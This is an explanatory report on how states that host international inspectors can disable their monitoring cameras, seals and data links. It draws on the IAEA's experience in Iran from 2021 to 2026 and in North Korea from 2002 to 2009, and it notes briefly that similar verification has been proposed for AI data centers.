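# How far host states can disable inspector-owned monitoring equipment, from nuclear sites to AI data centers

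## What does an inspector's equipment need from the state that hosts it?

Inspector-owned monitoring equipment consists of the cameras, seals, sensors and network devices that an inspecting body buys, programs and installs on a state's territory to check whether that state is keeping an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has worked with such equipment for decades. It owns its cameras, runs its own software on them and keeps them in sealed housings. The host state can still shut them off, because it supplies the electricity, the building and the permission to enter. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that Iran told the agency in June 2022 that 27 of its cameras had to be removed.

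The host is the state where the equipment is located, together with the companies that state can direct. The inspector is the international body or rival state that does the checking. Papers on AI verification call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier.

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on a state's nuclear material, which it makes under a binding treaty called a safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states have an agreement in force. Most of the work is accounting. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. Richter (2008), in *Containment and Surveillance*, cautions that they can only indicate that someone may have diverted material or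 misused a plant, and that they complement the accounting, though inspectors rely on them more at large automated plants.

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or cabinet. Seals give no physical protection and are not designed to, according to the IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. A surveillance camera takes still pictures at set intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more (Fournier 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*). Together, seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets an inspector say nothing relevant happened between two visits. If the record has a gap, last year's measurement of a container no longer establishes what is in it today.

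Researchers have proposed applying this arrangement to artificial intelligence. Developers train and run the most capable AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, which are housed by the thousand in data centers. Under the proposed agreements, states would limit what anyone may do with those chips and let an inspector check compliance, for instance with network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable. No international agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026, so the practical record of what a host can do to an inspector's equipment comes from nuclear plants.

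### Five kinds of control

Calling a camera "inspector-controlled" may mean any of five things: that the inspector owns it, designed it and holds its keys, controls the room it is in, supplies what it runs on, or holds its recordings. In practice, an inspector can have some of these kinds of control without the others.

Legal title is the easiest to establish. At the end of June 2025, the IAEA's asset registry listed about 55,600 active items in use at headquarters and in 59 states. They had cost the agency more than €259 million. It can take stock of remotely connected equipment from Vienna. But title matters less to the quality of the evidence than one might expect. Owning a device does not guarantee that it will yield data, and an inspector can also trust equipment that belongs to someone else. For example, the handbook describes a network of 142 neutron detectors owned by the operator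 of a plutonium powder plant. The agency still uses the readings, because it has added authentication measures to validate them.

Whether the host can fake the evidence depends on the equipment's design and its keys. The agency's current cameras belong to the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) family. *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, describes how they protect images. The camera first signs each image with a private key that it alone holds, so an image altered later will no longer match its signature. It then encrypts the image and writes it to a memory card. The inspectorate acts as certificate authority, issuing the digital certificates that distinguish a genuine camera from an impostor. If someone opens the housing, the camera destroys its keys. A host would have to defeat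 these protections to pass off a false image, but not to stop the camera from providing images at all.

Physical custody means actual control of the place where a device stands, regardless of who owns the device. The host nearly always has it. The camera has a tamper-indicating housing and the cabinets are sealed because, for weeks at a time, only the host's people are near the equipment.

The host state supplies electricity, light, a network connection and the right of entry. The inspector can replace some of these services for a while.

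Encryption separates possession of the recorded data from the ability to read it, so the host may hold a memory card that only the inspector can read but that the inspector cannot reach. A live link sends copies of the images out of the country as the camera makes them, but without one the images stay in the building until the inspector's next visit. Under an intermediate arrangement in Iran from February 2021, the IAEA still serviced its cameras but the data stayed in the country under seal, according to the agency's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022).

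### What the host supplies, and what the inspector can bring instead

Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), writing as IAEA staff in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, date the NGSS technology to about 2007 and its first use in the field to 2010. They expected the agency to need a successor from 2025. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it had almost finished moving its older cameras to NGSS modules. In the set-up described in Sandia's slides, each camera has its own memory card and battery. A cable connects it to a rack, where an interface unit retrieves the pictures and keeps a second copy, and a pair of mirrored 128-gigabyte drives keeps a third. Each unit in the rack has its own backup power. This makes the equipment fairly self-sufficient, though the host still contributes several things.

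**Electricity.** Fixed installations normally run on the plant's mains, and the inspector's alternative is a battery. How long it lasts depends on the load. According to the 2011 handbook, an electronic seal runs for two years on two lithium AA cells, and a portable single camera works for up to 100 days without external power. A mobile neutron detector, which travels with casks of spent fuel, can collect data for more than eight weeks. But a server that gathers images from up to six cameras has backup power for only about 48 hours. Fournier writes that the NGSS's batteries can run it for extended periods, and Sandia's slides list backup batteries in its camera and rack, but neither source gives a figure in days.

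Taking stills instead of film saves some power, the head of the IAEA's surveillance team told Fournier. Batteries still run flat, though, and someone has to come and change them. The agency's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a work plan for which it sought member states' support, lists power at off-grid sites among its expected problems, along with a shortage of batteries that stay reliable in extreme environments between maintenance visits.

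An inspector's camera needs light and a clear view. In an unlit hall, it records black frames even with full batteries, and according to the handbook, loss of light eventually makes the surveillance inconclusive. The agency's remedy is an LED lamp that works in air or under water, but only until its battery runs out. Cameras that measure depth with their own light source need no lighting from the plant, and the agency was evaluating some in 2022.

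An obstructed view is harder to fix. The handbook's standard layout for a storage area uses two or more cameras that together cover all of it. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States recommend at least two cameras at the stations where an enrichment plant fills and empties its uranium cylinders, in case one fails, is bumped or has its view blocked. The handbook also lists a laser range finder, then still in development, to detect an object held in front of the lens. These measures help the inspector notice an obstruction or see around it, but the host still decides where to park the crane and how high to stack the containers.

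**A data link.** Remote data transmission lets the agency collect images and readings at headquarters or a regional office instead of sending someone to fetch them. The link also carries "state of health" data, which show whether each device is working properly. The handbook says the agency's data center pulls these data from the connected systems every night. In 2010, about 140 of the agency's roughly 400 surveillance systems had such a connection. The 2022–2023 programme lists 148 nuclear facilities in 33 states on the network, which by 2021 carried about a terabyte a month.

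The link can run over a telephone line, the public internet or even the plant's own internal network, with encryption protecting the contents. All of these lines pass through the host's territory, and most are run by companies the host can instruct. The alternative is a satellite link, and the IAEA has one that it controls completely, with three antennas at its Vienna headquarters that together cover the globe. But the link also needs a dish at the plant, which requires power, a mounting point with a clear view of the sky and the host's consent. A host that objected could also jam the signal. The handbook describes the NGSS as sending data home by remote connection "where allowed".

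Local storage gives better protection against a lost connection, because the camera keeps recording and saves pictures to its card until someone restores the link or collects them. Modern Power Systems reported that after the link from Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya plant was down from 30 May to 12 June 2022, the IAEA began downloading the images its cameras had recorded during the outage.

An inspector's cameras need floor and wall space in the operator's plant. Sandia's slides allow up to eight NGSS cameras per rack, and the system also needs cable runs and wall brackets. An all-in-one unit saves space by combining camera, recorder and battery in one housing, and wireless connections inside the plant reduce cabling, but the equipment must still be mounted on the operator's walls.

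The new shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chornobyl shows how long it can take to get inspectors' equipment running even when nobody objects. The IAEA's 2022–2023 programme reports that the operator had completed a year of pilot operation, but the agency could not approve the safeguards procedures because the equipment had not been installed. The contract for the supporting infrastructure was still unsigned. The agency hoped to have everything tested and authorised by the end of 2022. Three years later, after Russia's invasion, it did not expect even the infrastructure to be complete until 2026.

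**Service visits.** The IAEA runs an unattended system at headquarters for at least 90 days before sending it into the field, because that is about how long it will have to run between visits. The agency's equipment in Iran had the same service interval, which the IAEA calls "necessary". Between visits, inspectors rely on redundancy, preventive maintenance and remote diagnosis, and these work well. In the year to June 2025, the agency's cameras, radiation monitors and electronic seals exceeded 99.9% availability, defined as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. Technicians could mostly get into the sites behind that figure, so it doesn't show how the same equipment would perform after a year without them.

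The NGSS keeps all its sensitive parts in an electronically sealed core module, so a third party can replace the other parts without casting doubt on the images. In principle, the host's own staff could do the work. This saves the inspector a trip, but it doesn't help if the host has stopped cooperating.

The inspector has almost no substitute for **visas, customs clearance and escorts**. A technician needs permission to enter the country and then the plant, where the operator's staff will usually accompany them. Spare parts need clearance too. Most equipment travels with IAEA staff or as cargo, according to *What equipment is used for IAEA safeguards activities?*, so it goes through the same border officials as any other freight. The agency has regional offices in Canada and Japan, which shortens some trips. An inspector could also keep spares under seal inside the host country.

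Equipment maintenance fell behind during the pandemic because quarantine rules in many countries held travelling staff for several weeks at a time. According to the 2022–2023 programme, the backlog of work on non-critical equipment was expected to strain the agency's staff throughout 2022. No government had aimed those rules at inspectors, but a host that wanted to slow inspectors down could use the same rules and give similarly ordinary reasons.

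Most substitutes for services the state provides still depend on inspectors' access to the site, because batteries, memory cards, lamps and satellite dishes all eventually need servicing. Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a possible diversion route with two devices that work on different principles, such as a seal and a camera, so that no single trick or fault defeats both. But a refused visa leaves both without service. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that had been counted separately.

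### How long the record lasts after a refused visit

According to the handbook, the portable camera runs for up to 100 days on its batteries and stores up to 150,000 images on a 2-gigabyte card. It can record until the batteries run out or the card fills, whichever comes first. The time the card takes to fill is the number of images it holds multiplied by the interval between them.

At one picture a minute, the card lasts 150,000 minutes, or 104 days, so the battery runs out first. At one every ten minutes, the card would last almost three years, and only the battery would limit the camera. At one a second, the card fills in under 42 hours. To cover a 90-day gap between visits, the inspector has to leave at least 52 seconds between pictures, or about 58 to use the whole battery. To keep the camera from missing a removal, the handbook calls for an interval much shorter than the fastest time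 in which anyone could remove the material, and short enough to catch at least two pictures of any movement. In a store where nothing moves without a crane, a one-minute interval may be short enough.

Newer drives hold much more data, so power is now a likelier limit than storage. A 128-gigabyte drive holds 64 times as much as that card, although NGSS pictures are larger and up to four cameras may share a drive.

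Suppose an inspector services the portable camera on day 0, sets it to take one picture a minute and plans to return on day 90. On day 90 the host refuses entry but leaves the camera alone. The camera keeps taking pictures until about day 100, because its designers left a ten-day margin beyond the normal visit.

A bigger installation fares worse. If the host cuts mains power to the six-camera server on day 30, its 48 hours of backup keep it fully operating only until about day 32. If the host then refuses the visit on day 90, what the inspector knows and what data it has depend on the link. The table assumes that the link can run on the same backup power and that it sends images as the cameras take them and a status report every night.

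| What the host does | Link to the inspector | Recording ends | First sign of trouble | Latest images in the inspector's hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the day-90 visit to the battery camera | None | Day 100 | Refusal on day 90 | Day 0 |
| Refuses the day-90 visit to the battery camera | Live | Day 100 | Refusal on day 90 | Day 100 |
| Cuts the server's mains on day 30, refuses the day-90 visit | None | Day 32 | Refusal on day 90 | Day 0 |
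| Cuts the server's mains on day 30, refuses the day-90 visit | Live | Day 32 | Status report by day 31 | Day 32 |
| Cuts the server's mains and the link on day 30, refuses the day-90 visit | Live until day 30 | Day 32 | Silence by day 31 | Day 30 |

In each of these cases, the link gets the images out of the building and brings the warning forward, from day 90 to day 31 for the server, but it does not make the recording last longer. Without the link, the inspector learns on day 90 only that it is not allowed in. It can work out from the specification that the portable camera will stop around day 100, but until it next gets inside, it cannot tell whether the camera was still running on day 91 or whether somebody covered it on day 2. Until then, a hundred days of signed and encrypted images sit on a card in the building. The host cannot read the images or alter them undetected, but it can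 throw the card away.

When the link also goes dead, the inspector knows within a day that something has happened, but not what. A dug-up cable and a deliberate disconnection look the same from Vienna. The agency's 99.9% figure is little help in telling them apart, because it covers the instruments and not the lines that carry their data. The agency usually settles the question by sending someone to look, which again requires the host's permission.

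## What happened when Iran ordered the IAEA's cameras removed?

Between February 2021 and November 2026, Iran used nearly every kind of control a host has over an inspector's equipment. It kept the recordings, let a date for servicing the equipment pass, removed four cameras itself and had the IAEA remove others. Since June 2025 it has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Most of the gaps in the agency's knowledge of Iran's uranium date from the bombing, three years after the cameras were removed.

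The cameras that Iran ordered removed had been installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). In the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required in return for the lifting of economic sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

Much of the added monitoring concerned centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope U-235. Power reactors usually need uranium that is a few per cent U-235, while weapons need about 90%. Cameras filmed the workshops where Iran makes rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts of a centrifuge. An inspector who knows how many of these parts Iran has made can work out the largest number of centrifuges it could be running, including any at an undeclared plant.

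The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran stopped observing some of the deal's limits a year later and dropped the remaining operational ones in January 2020, but the extra monitoring continued for another year.

### Recordings the inspectors could not collect

In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop the deal's voluntary transparency measures on the 23rd, under a law its parliament had passed. On 21 February, Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, agreed on a stopgap of up to three months with Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI). The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), a report to the agency's board dated 7 September, gives the terms. The agency's devices would keep recording, but the data would stay in Iran. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could use the recordings to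 fill in the missing months.

On 24 May Grossi and Salehi extended the arrangement by a month. Four days later Iran wrote that the arrangement had lapsed and that it would not renew it, but that it had decided not to erase the recordings and would keep them for up to a month. Iran evidently believed it could decide whether to erase an inspector's recordings. Grossi asked what would happen after 24 June and got no reply. The agency had only informal word from the Iranian authorities that its equipment was still running.

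In August Grossi reminded Iran that the three-month service interval would end around the 24th, but no visit took place by then. On 12 September Salehi's successor, Mohammad Eslami, agreed to let inspectors in. From 20 to 22 September they serviced the devices and replaced the storage media at every site but one, according to the IAEA's 26 September update, also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Some of the equipment had by then gone 118 days without the agency being able to confirm that it was working. A portable camera's batteries would not last that long, but mains power may well have kept the devices in Iran running.

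The replaced media stayed in Iran under two seals, one from the IAEA and one from the AEOI, so that each side could see whether the other had tampered with the media.

Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants during these months, but they could no longer get in daily on request. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, they could count the groups of centrifuges installed in the halls, but they could not tell how many more centrifuges Iran had made and stored elsewhere. The deal had also limited heavy water, which some reactors need. The agency judged from satellite pictures that Iran's heavy water plant was still operating, but it had no figure for the plant's output.

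### The missing recordings from Karaj

The site that inspectors could not enter in September was a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, near Tehran. On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the workshop. Iran then removed the IAEA's four cameras and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September, at a site belonging to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. One camera was destroyed and another badly damaged, while two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining them. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among the pieces.

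Grossi doubted that the unit had simply vanished. The AEOI answered that the sabotage had destroyed the records, according to *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Either account is possible. The agency cannot determine when the unit disappeared, because Iran removed the cameras and kept them for ten weeks before any inspector saw them.

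Iran turned inspectors away from the Karaj workshop once in September and twice in October when they tried to install new cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's envoy to the agency, wrote in a post quoted by EA WorldView (2021) that Karaj was still under security and judicial investigation. He added that Iran's decisions about monitoring equipment were political and that the agency should not treat them as an entitlement.

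Iran also told the IAEA that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack. Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea (The New Arab, *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack*, 2021).

Iran could not easily check a denial. In December the AEOI's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, pointed out that Iran could not open the cameras without the IAEA's agreement, according to IRNA (2021), Iran's state news agency. Because the housing is sealed to prevent tampering, even an honest host cannot inspect on its own what a foreign body has installed in a sensitive building.

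Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in mid-December. Under the published terms (IAEA, 2021), the agency would give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information to analyse in the presence of its inspectors, then install new cameras in the workshop before the end of the month. Examining a sample cannot show that the installed cameras are identical to it, but Iran accepted the arrangement and the IAEA installed the new cameras.

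By then, Karaj had been without cameras for about six months. The agency could not rule out that Iran had made centrifuge parts there in the meantime, and it concluded that it would never recover a complete record of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. It still expected to be able to check Iran's eventual declarations against the existing recordings.

In the following months Iran let the agency install cameras in two new workshops, at Isfahan and Natanz. It also moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, where inspectors could tell immediately in April 2022 that the machines were not running, because the agency's seals on them were in place. The cameras at Isfahan were recording, but the agency could not collect their memory cards, so it could not confirm whether production had begun there (IAEA, 2022). Iran's envoy said that the agency would not get the cards until Iran resumed implementing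 the deal, according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

### The order of 8 June 2022

On 6 June 2022 Grossi told the IAEA's 35-state board of governors that Iran had not credibly explained what inspectors had found at three undeclared sites. That week the board passed a resolution, unrelated to the cameras, that expressed "profound concern" and called on Iran to cooperate.

In a letter dated 8 June, Iran told the agency that it would have the cameras installed under the deal removed, along with a device at Natanz that continuously measured the uranium's enrichment level and a flow meter at the heavy water plant. In the passage the IAEA quotes, Iran's stated reason is that it had accepted this equipment beyond its commitments under its safeguards agreement, though the timing suggests retaliation for the censure. Eslami announced at about the same time that Iran had installed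 new centrifuges and begun feeding them with gas.

IAEA inspectors took down the first cameras on 9 June, at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops at Isfahan, and stored them and the data at the same sites under the agency's seals. News reports generally said that Iran removed the cameras. Iran had ordered the removal, but its letter also asked the agency to arrange for inspectors to be present. On 8 June, Eslami said on television that his organisation had already "put an end" to the work of some of the cameras. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that removing all 27 would take "some time".

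This removal left the IAEA better off than the camera loss at Karaj had, because the inspectors knew what they had put into storage and had sealed it themselves. But Iran still had the cameras and the data in its own buildings, and nothing was recording in the workshops.

The 27 cameras that Iran ordered removed were about two-fifths of the agency's cameras in the country. World Nuclear News reported from Grossi's press conference that around 40 others, which the safeguards agreement covered, stayed in place. Inspectors kept visiting the declared plants and measuring the uranium there.

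### Why three to four weeks?

Grossi said the damage could still be limited if Iran left the stored data under seal and allowed the equipment back within three to four weeks. The agency might then be able to check Iran's declarations against its recordings. After a longer break, it would need "significantly more stringent" measures to confirm the declarations. He said missing the deadline would be a "fatal blow" to the agency's ability to give the deal's parties the accuracy they required.

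Grossi did not publish a calculation behind the limit, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If a workshop can make at most *r* rotors a day, its output after *d* unwatched days could be anywhere from zero to *r* × *d*. If *r* were 10, to take a hypothetical figure, the agency would be unsure about as many as 280 rotors after four weeks and about 3,650 after a year. Inspectors might narrow the four-week range with other evidence, such as how much raw material the workshop used, but a year of unwatched production could yield enough centrifuges for a whole enrichment plant. The estimate of *r* also becomes less reliable over time, because the host can bring in more machines while nobody is watching.

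The four weeks ended on 7 July 2022, and Iran had not let the equipment back. In May 2023 it allowed a partial return, with cameras at workshops in Isfahan and enrichment monitors at two of the enrichment plants. The agency still could not collect the workshop recordings, which in any case could not have shown what the workshops made during the eleven months without cameras.

Three years later, the agency still could not verify the number of Iran's centrifuges, among other things. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board dated 4 June, dates the start of this gap in the agency's knowledge to February 2021, when it lost access to the workshops. Until the summer of 2022, Iran could have filled much of the gap by handing over the memory cards. Once the cameras had been down for more than a few weeks, the cards no longer covered the whole period,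 and Iran could not restore the missing part.

### The bombing of 2025 and the closed sites

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing its failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on the 13th, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

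Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi maintained that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement, but he still negotiated. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including those that had been bombed. Iran also agreed to report on the condition of the bombed sites.

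The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. United Nations sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force on 28 September. On 20 November the board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day.

Even then, Iran allowed some inspections. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that had not been bombed, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not visited any of the bombed facilities.

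The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. But the fighting resumed. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors entered only Bushehr.

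On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). New penalties are unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the referral and both can veto penalties in the Council. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access but did not get it, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

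The agency wrote in its next report to member states, on 13 November, that it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant Iran had declared the day before the first attacks. Seventeen months later, it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

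### Which loss came from which event

| What the agency cannot establish | Start of the gap | What started it | What has kept it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many centrifuges Iran has | February 2021 | Iran withheld the recordings and access to the workshops | Lost data at Karaj in 2021, removal of the cameras in 2022 |
| How much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate Iran has produced since | February 2021 | Iran withheld data and access | Removal of the deal's monitoring equipment in 2022 |
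| How much enriched uranium Iran has, and where | June 2025 | The attacks, which halted inspections | Iran's refusal to report or give access, renewed war in 2026 |
| What the fourth enrichment plant contains | Never inspected | The attacks, which forced inspectors to cancel their first visit | Iran's refusal to give access, renewed war in 2026 |

The IAEA's ability to verify Iran's enriched uranium depended little on the 27 cameras. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025, three years after the cameras were removed, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, and the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98%. Inspectors could do this because Iran was still letting them into the enrichment plants under its safeguards agreement.

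The gap that opened in June 2025 is therefore more urgent. Grossi has said the 60% material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and decided to build them. He added that this does not mean Iran has any bombs. The agency aims to check such material every month.

Iran would need both centrifuges and uranium to run a secret enrichment plant. Between 2022 and June 2025, the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, but it could still check whether the declared uranium was in place. Since then it has been able to check neither, so the gap in the centrifuge count is more dangerous now than when Iran created it.

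Responsibility for the uranium gap is harder to divide than it appears in the table. The attacks started the gap, and the agency decided to withdraw its inspectors. But the first round of attacks lasted only 12 days. Inspectors were able to travel to Iran in October and November 2025, when they made ten visits to facilities at Bushehr and Tehran that had not been bombed. From the autumn until the next war, Iran's refusal was the main reason they could not visit the bombed sites. Since February 2026, both war and Iran's refusal have been obstacles.

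### Iran's reasons and the agency's answers

Iran changed its argument after the June 2025 bombing. In 2021 and 2022, it had argued that it owed the agency nothing beyond its safeguards agreement, a claim that depends on the legal difference between voluntary and binding measures. After the bombing, Iran also refused access that the agreement itself required, which this argument could not justify.

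In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran wrote that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that inspections would conflict with its essential security. It added that removing the threats would create the conditions for further cooperation. Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats, and that the IAEA was ready to begin discussing special arrangements for the bombed sites immediately.

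The practical part of Iran's argument is the weaker one. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany, citing Grossi, told the board that no technical reason now prevented access (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nobody from outside Iran has entered the sites to check how dangerous they are. But the agency has also made requests that don't require visiting them. It wants a written report on the bombed facilities and their uranium, and in February it offered to review the fourth enrichment plant's design documents at the AEOI's headquarters in Tehran. Iran has provided neither the report nor the documents.

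Iran's security argument is stronger, and it can explain why Iran withholds even written declarations. Disclosing where its 60% enriched uranium is would help anyone planning another strike. In November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about the American president's repeated public threats against its nuclear facilities and about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. It also stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the return of inspectors and wrote that it could resume work at short notice. Iran is asking for protection from attack, which the agency cannot provide.

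After the referral, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed the attacks for the non-compliance itself, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which the board adopted on 12 June 2025, the day before the first bombs fell, over a dispute that went back to 2019.

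### What Iran gained and paid

Since February 2021 no outside body has been able to count Iran's centrifuges. The IAEA cannot tell whether Iran has built a secret enrichment plant, but either way, the lack of a count would be valuable to a state that wanted to keep that option.

Iran also gained bargaining power, at least for a while. It promised to hand over the memory cards if the 2015 deal was revived, which never happened. The cards lost much of their value once the cameras had been down for a month, because nobody could still use them to reconstruct the full count. Since 2025 Iran has bargained with access to the bombed sites in a similar way. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification, but as part of a diplomatic agreement.

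Iran faced little immediate penalty for removing the cameras. The board's censure in June 2022 and its finding of non-compliance three years later were both about the undeclared locations. The referral of September 2026 was based on Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement, which did not cover the 27 cameras. The closest thing to a penalty was the return of United Nations sanctions after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the 2015 deal. The removal of the cameras was one of many steps in that deal's collapse.

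The later consequences are harder to measure. If Iran now declared its true number of centrifuges, it could not use the IAEA's recordings to prove it. Any new agreement would probably involve more intrusive inspections than the ones Iran ended, as Grossi warned in 2022. The IAEA's reports do not show how much doubts about Iran's centrifuges influenced Israel and the United States when they decided to attack. Inspectors had still been visiting the enrichment plants that the two countries bombed at Natanz and Fordow.

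## How have other hosts shut out monitoring equipment, and what did it cost them?

North Korea ordered inspectors' cameras out three times between 2002 and 2009, before Iran did the same. Iraq obstructed a United Nations commission's cameras in 1997, and in 1990 the Soviet Union held up an American X-ray scanner at the gate of a missile factory. In Ukraine, ceasefire monitors lost cameras and drones to gunfire and jamming before the Russian invasion, and the IAEA lost its data links to two nuclear sites during it.

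### North Korea in 2002, 2008 and 2009

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium work at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. On 12 December 2002 North Korea told the agency that it would restart the site and asked it to remove the seals and cameras from all the country's nuclear facilities. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, replied the same day, urging North Korea not to remove anything on its own and proposing an urgent meeting of technical experts, according to the IAEA's report to its board.

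North Korea waited nine days, then on 21 December cut most of the seals at its 5-megawatt reactor and interfered with the cameras there (IAEA, 2002). The next day it removed the seals in the reactor's spent fuel pond, which held some 8,000 irradiated fuel rods. On 23 and 24 December it did the same at the plant that makes fuel rods and at the reprocessing plant, which can extract plutonium from used ones, according to a later IAEA (2002) statement.

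North Korea then told the inspectors to leave. ElBaradei wrote back that they needed to stay to install new seals and cameras and to be present when North Korea loaded the reactor (IAEA, 2002). North Korean officials told the inspectors that they would not respond to his letter, and the inspectors arranged to fly out on 31 December.

In an IAEA account, Yousry Abushady, who headed the agency's safeguards unit for North Korea, recalled that the authorities covered the cameras and pointed them at the wall. Inspectors still retrieved the video cards and tapes from all 15 cameras, while about a hundred officials and staff watched. The account most likely describes December 2002, since it describes the North Koreans cutting the seals themselves and refers to the facilities as frozen. If so, the agency left with its recordings up to the point when monitoring stopped, which it has not managed to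 do in Iran.

North Korea said that it was restarting the site to produce electricity and that the agency had failed to respond to its request, according to the Southeast Missourian's *N. Korea moves to restart its nuke program*. The agency had responded but had not agreed to the request. North Korea was short of energy. Dawn reported that the United States and its partners had moved to halt oil supplies to the country after the Americans accused it of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. But a 5-megawatt reactor adds very little to a national grid, and breaking the seals on spent fuel produces no electricity. The fuel was useful for its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

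Inspectors returned in July 2007, after four and a half years away. North Korea had agreed that February to close Yongbyon under a disarmament-for-aid deal with five countries. As part of that deal, the agency verified the closure under an ad hoc arrangement, but its ordinary safeguards did not resume.

In August 2008 North Korea announced that it planned to restart Yongbyon because it was angry that the United States had not taken it off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to Dawn's *N. Korea asks IAEA to remove seals from plant*. Inspectors then noticed that North Korea was bringing back equipment it had earlier taken out. On 22 September it asked them to remove the seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant so that it could run tests, which it said would not involve nuclear material. But by 24 September, when the inspectors had finished removing them, North Korea said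 it would bring nuclear material into the plant within a week and give inspectors no further access there, the IAEA (2008) reported.

On 9 October North Korea closed the rest of Yongbyon's facilities to the inspectors but let them stay at the site, according to UN News' *DPR Korea*. Two days later the United States took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. On 13 October North Korea reopened the reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant to the inspectors and let the agency put its seals and cameras back, according to an IAEA (2008) press release. The reprocessing plant had been without them for about three weeks.

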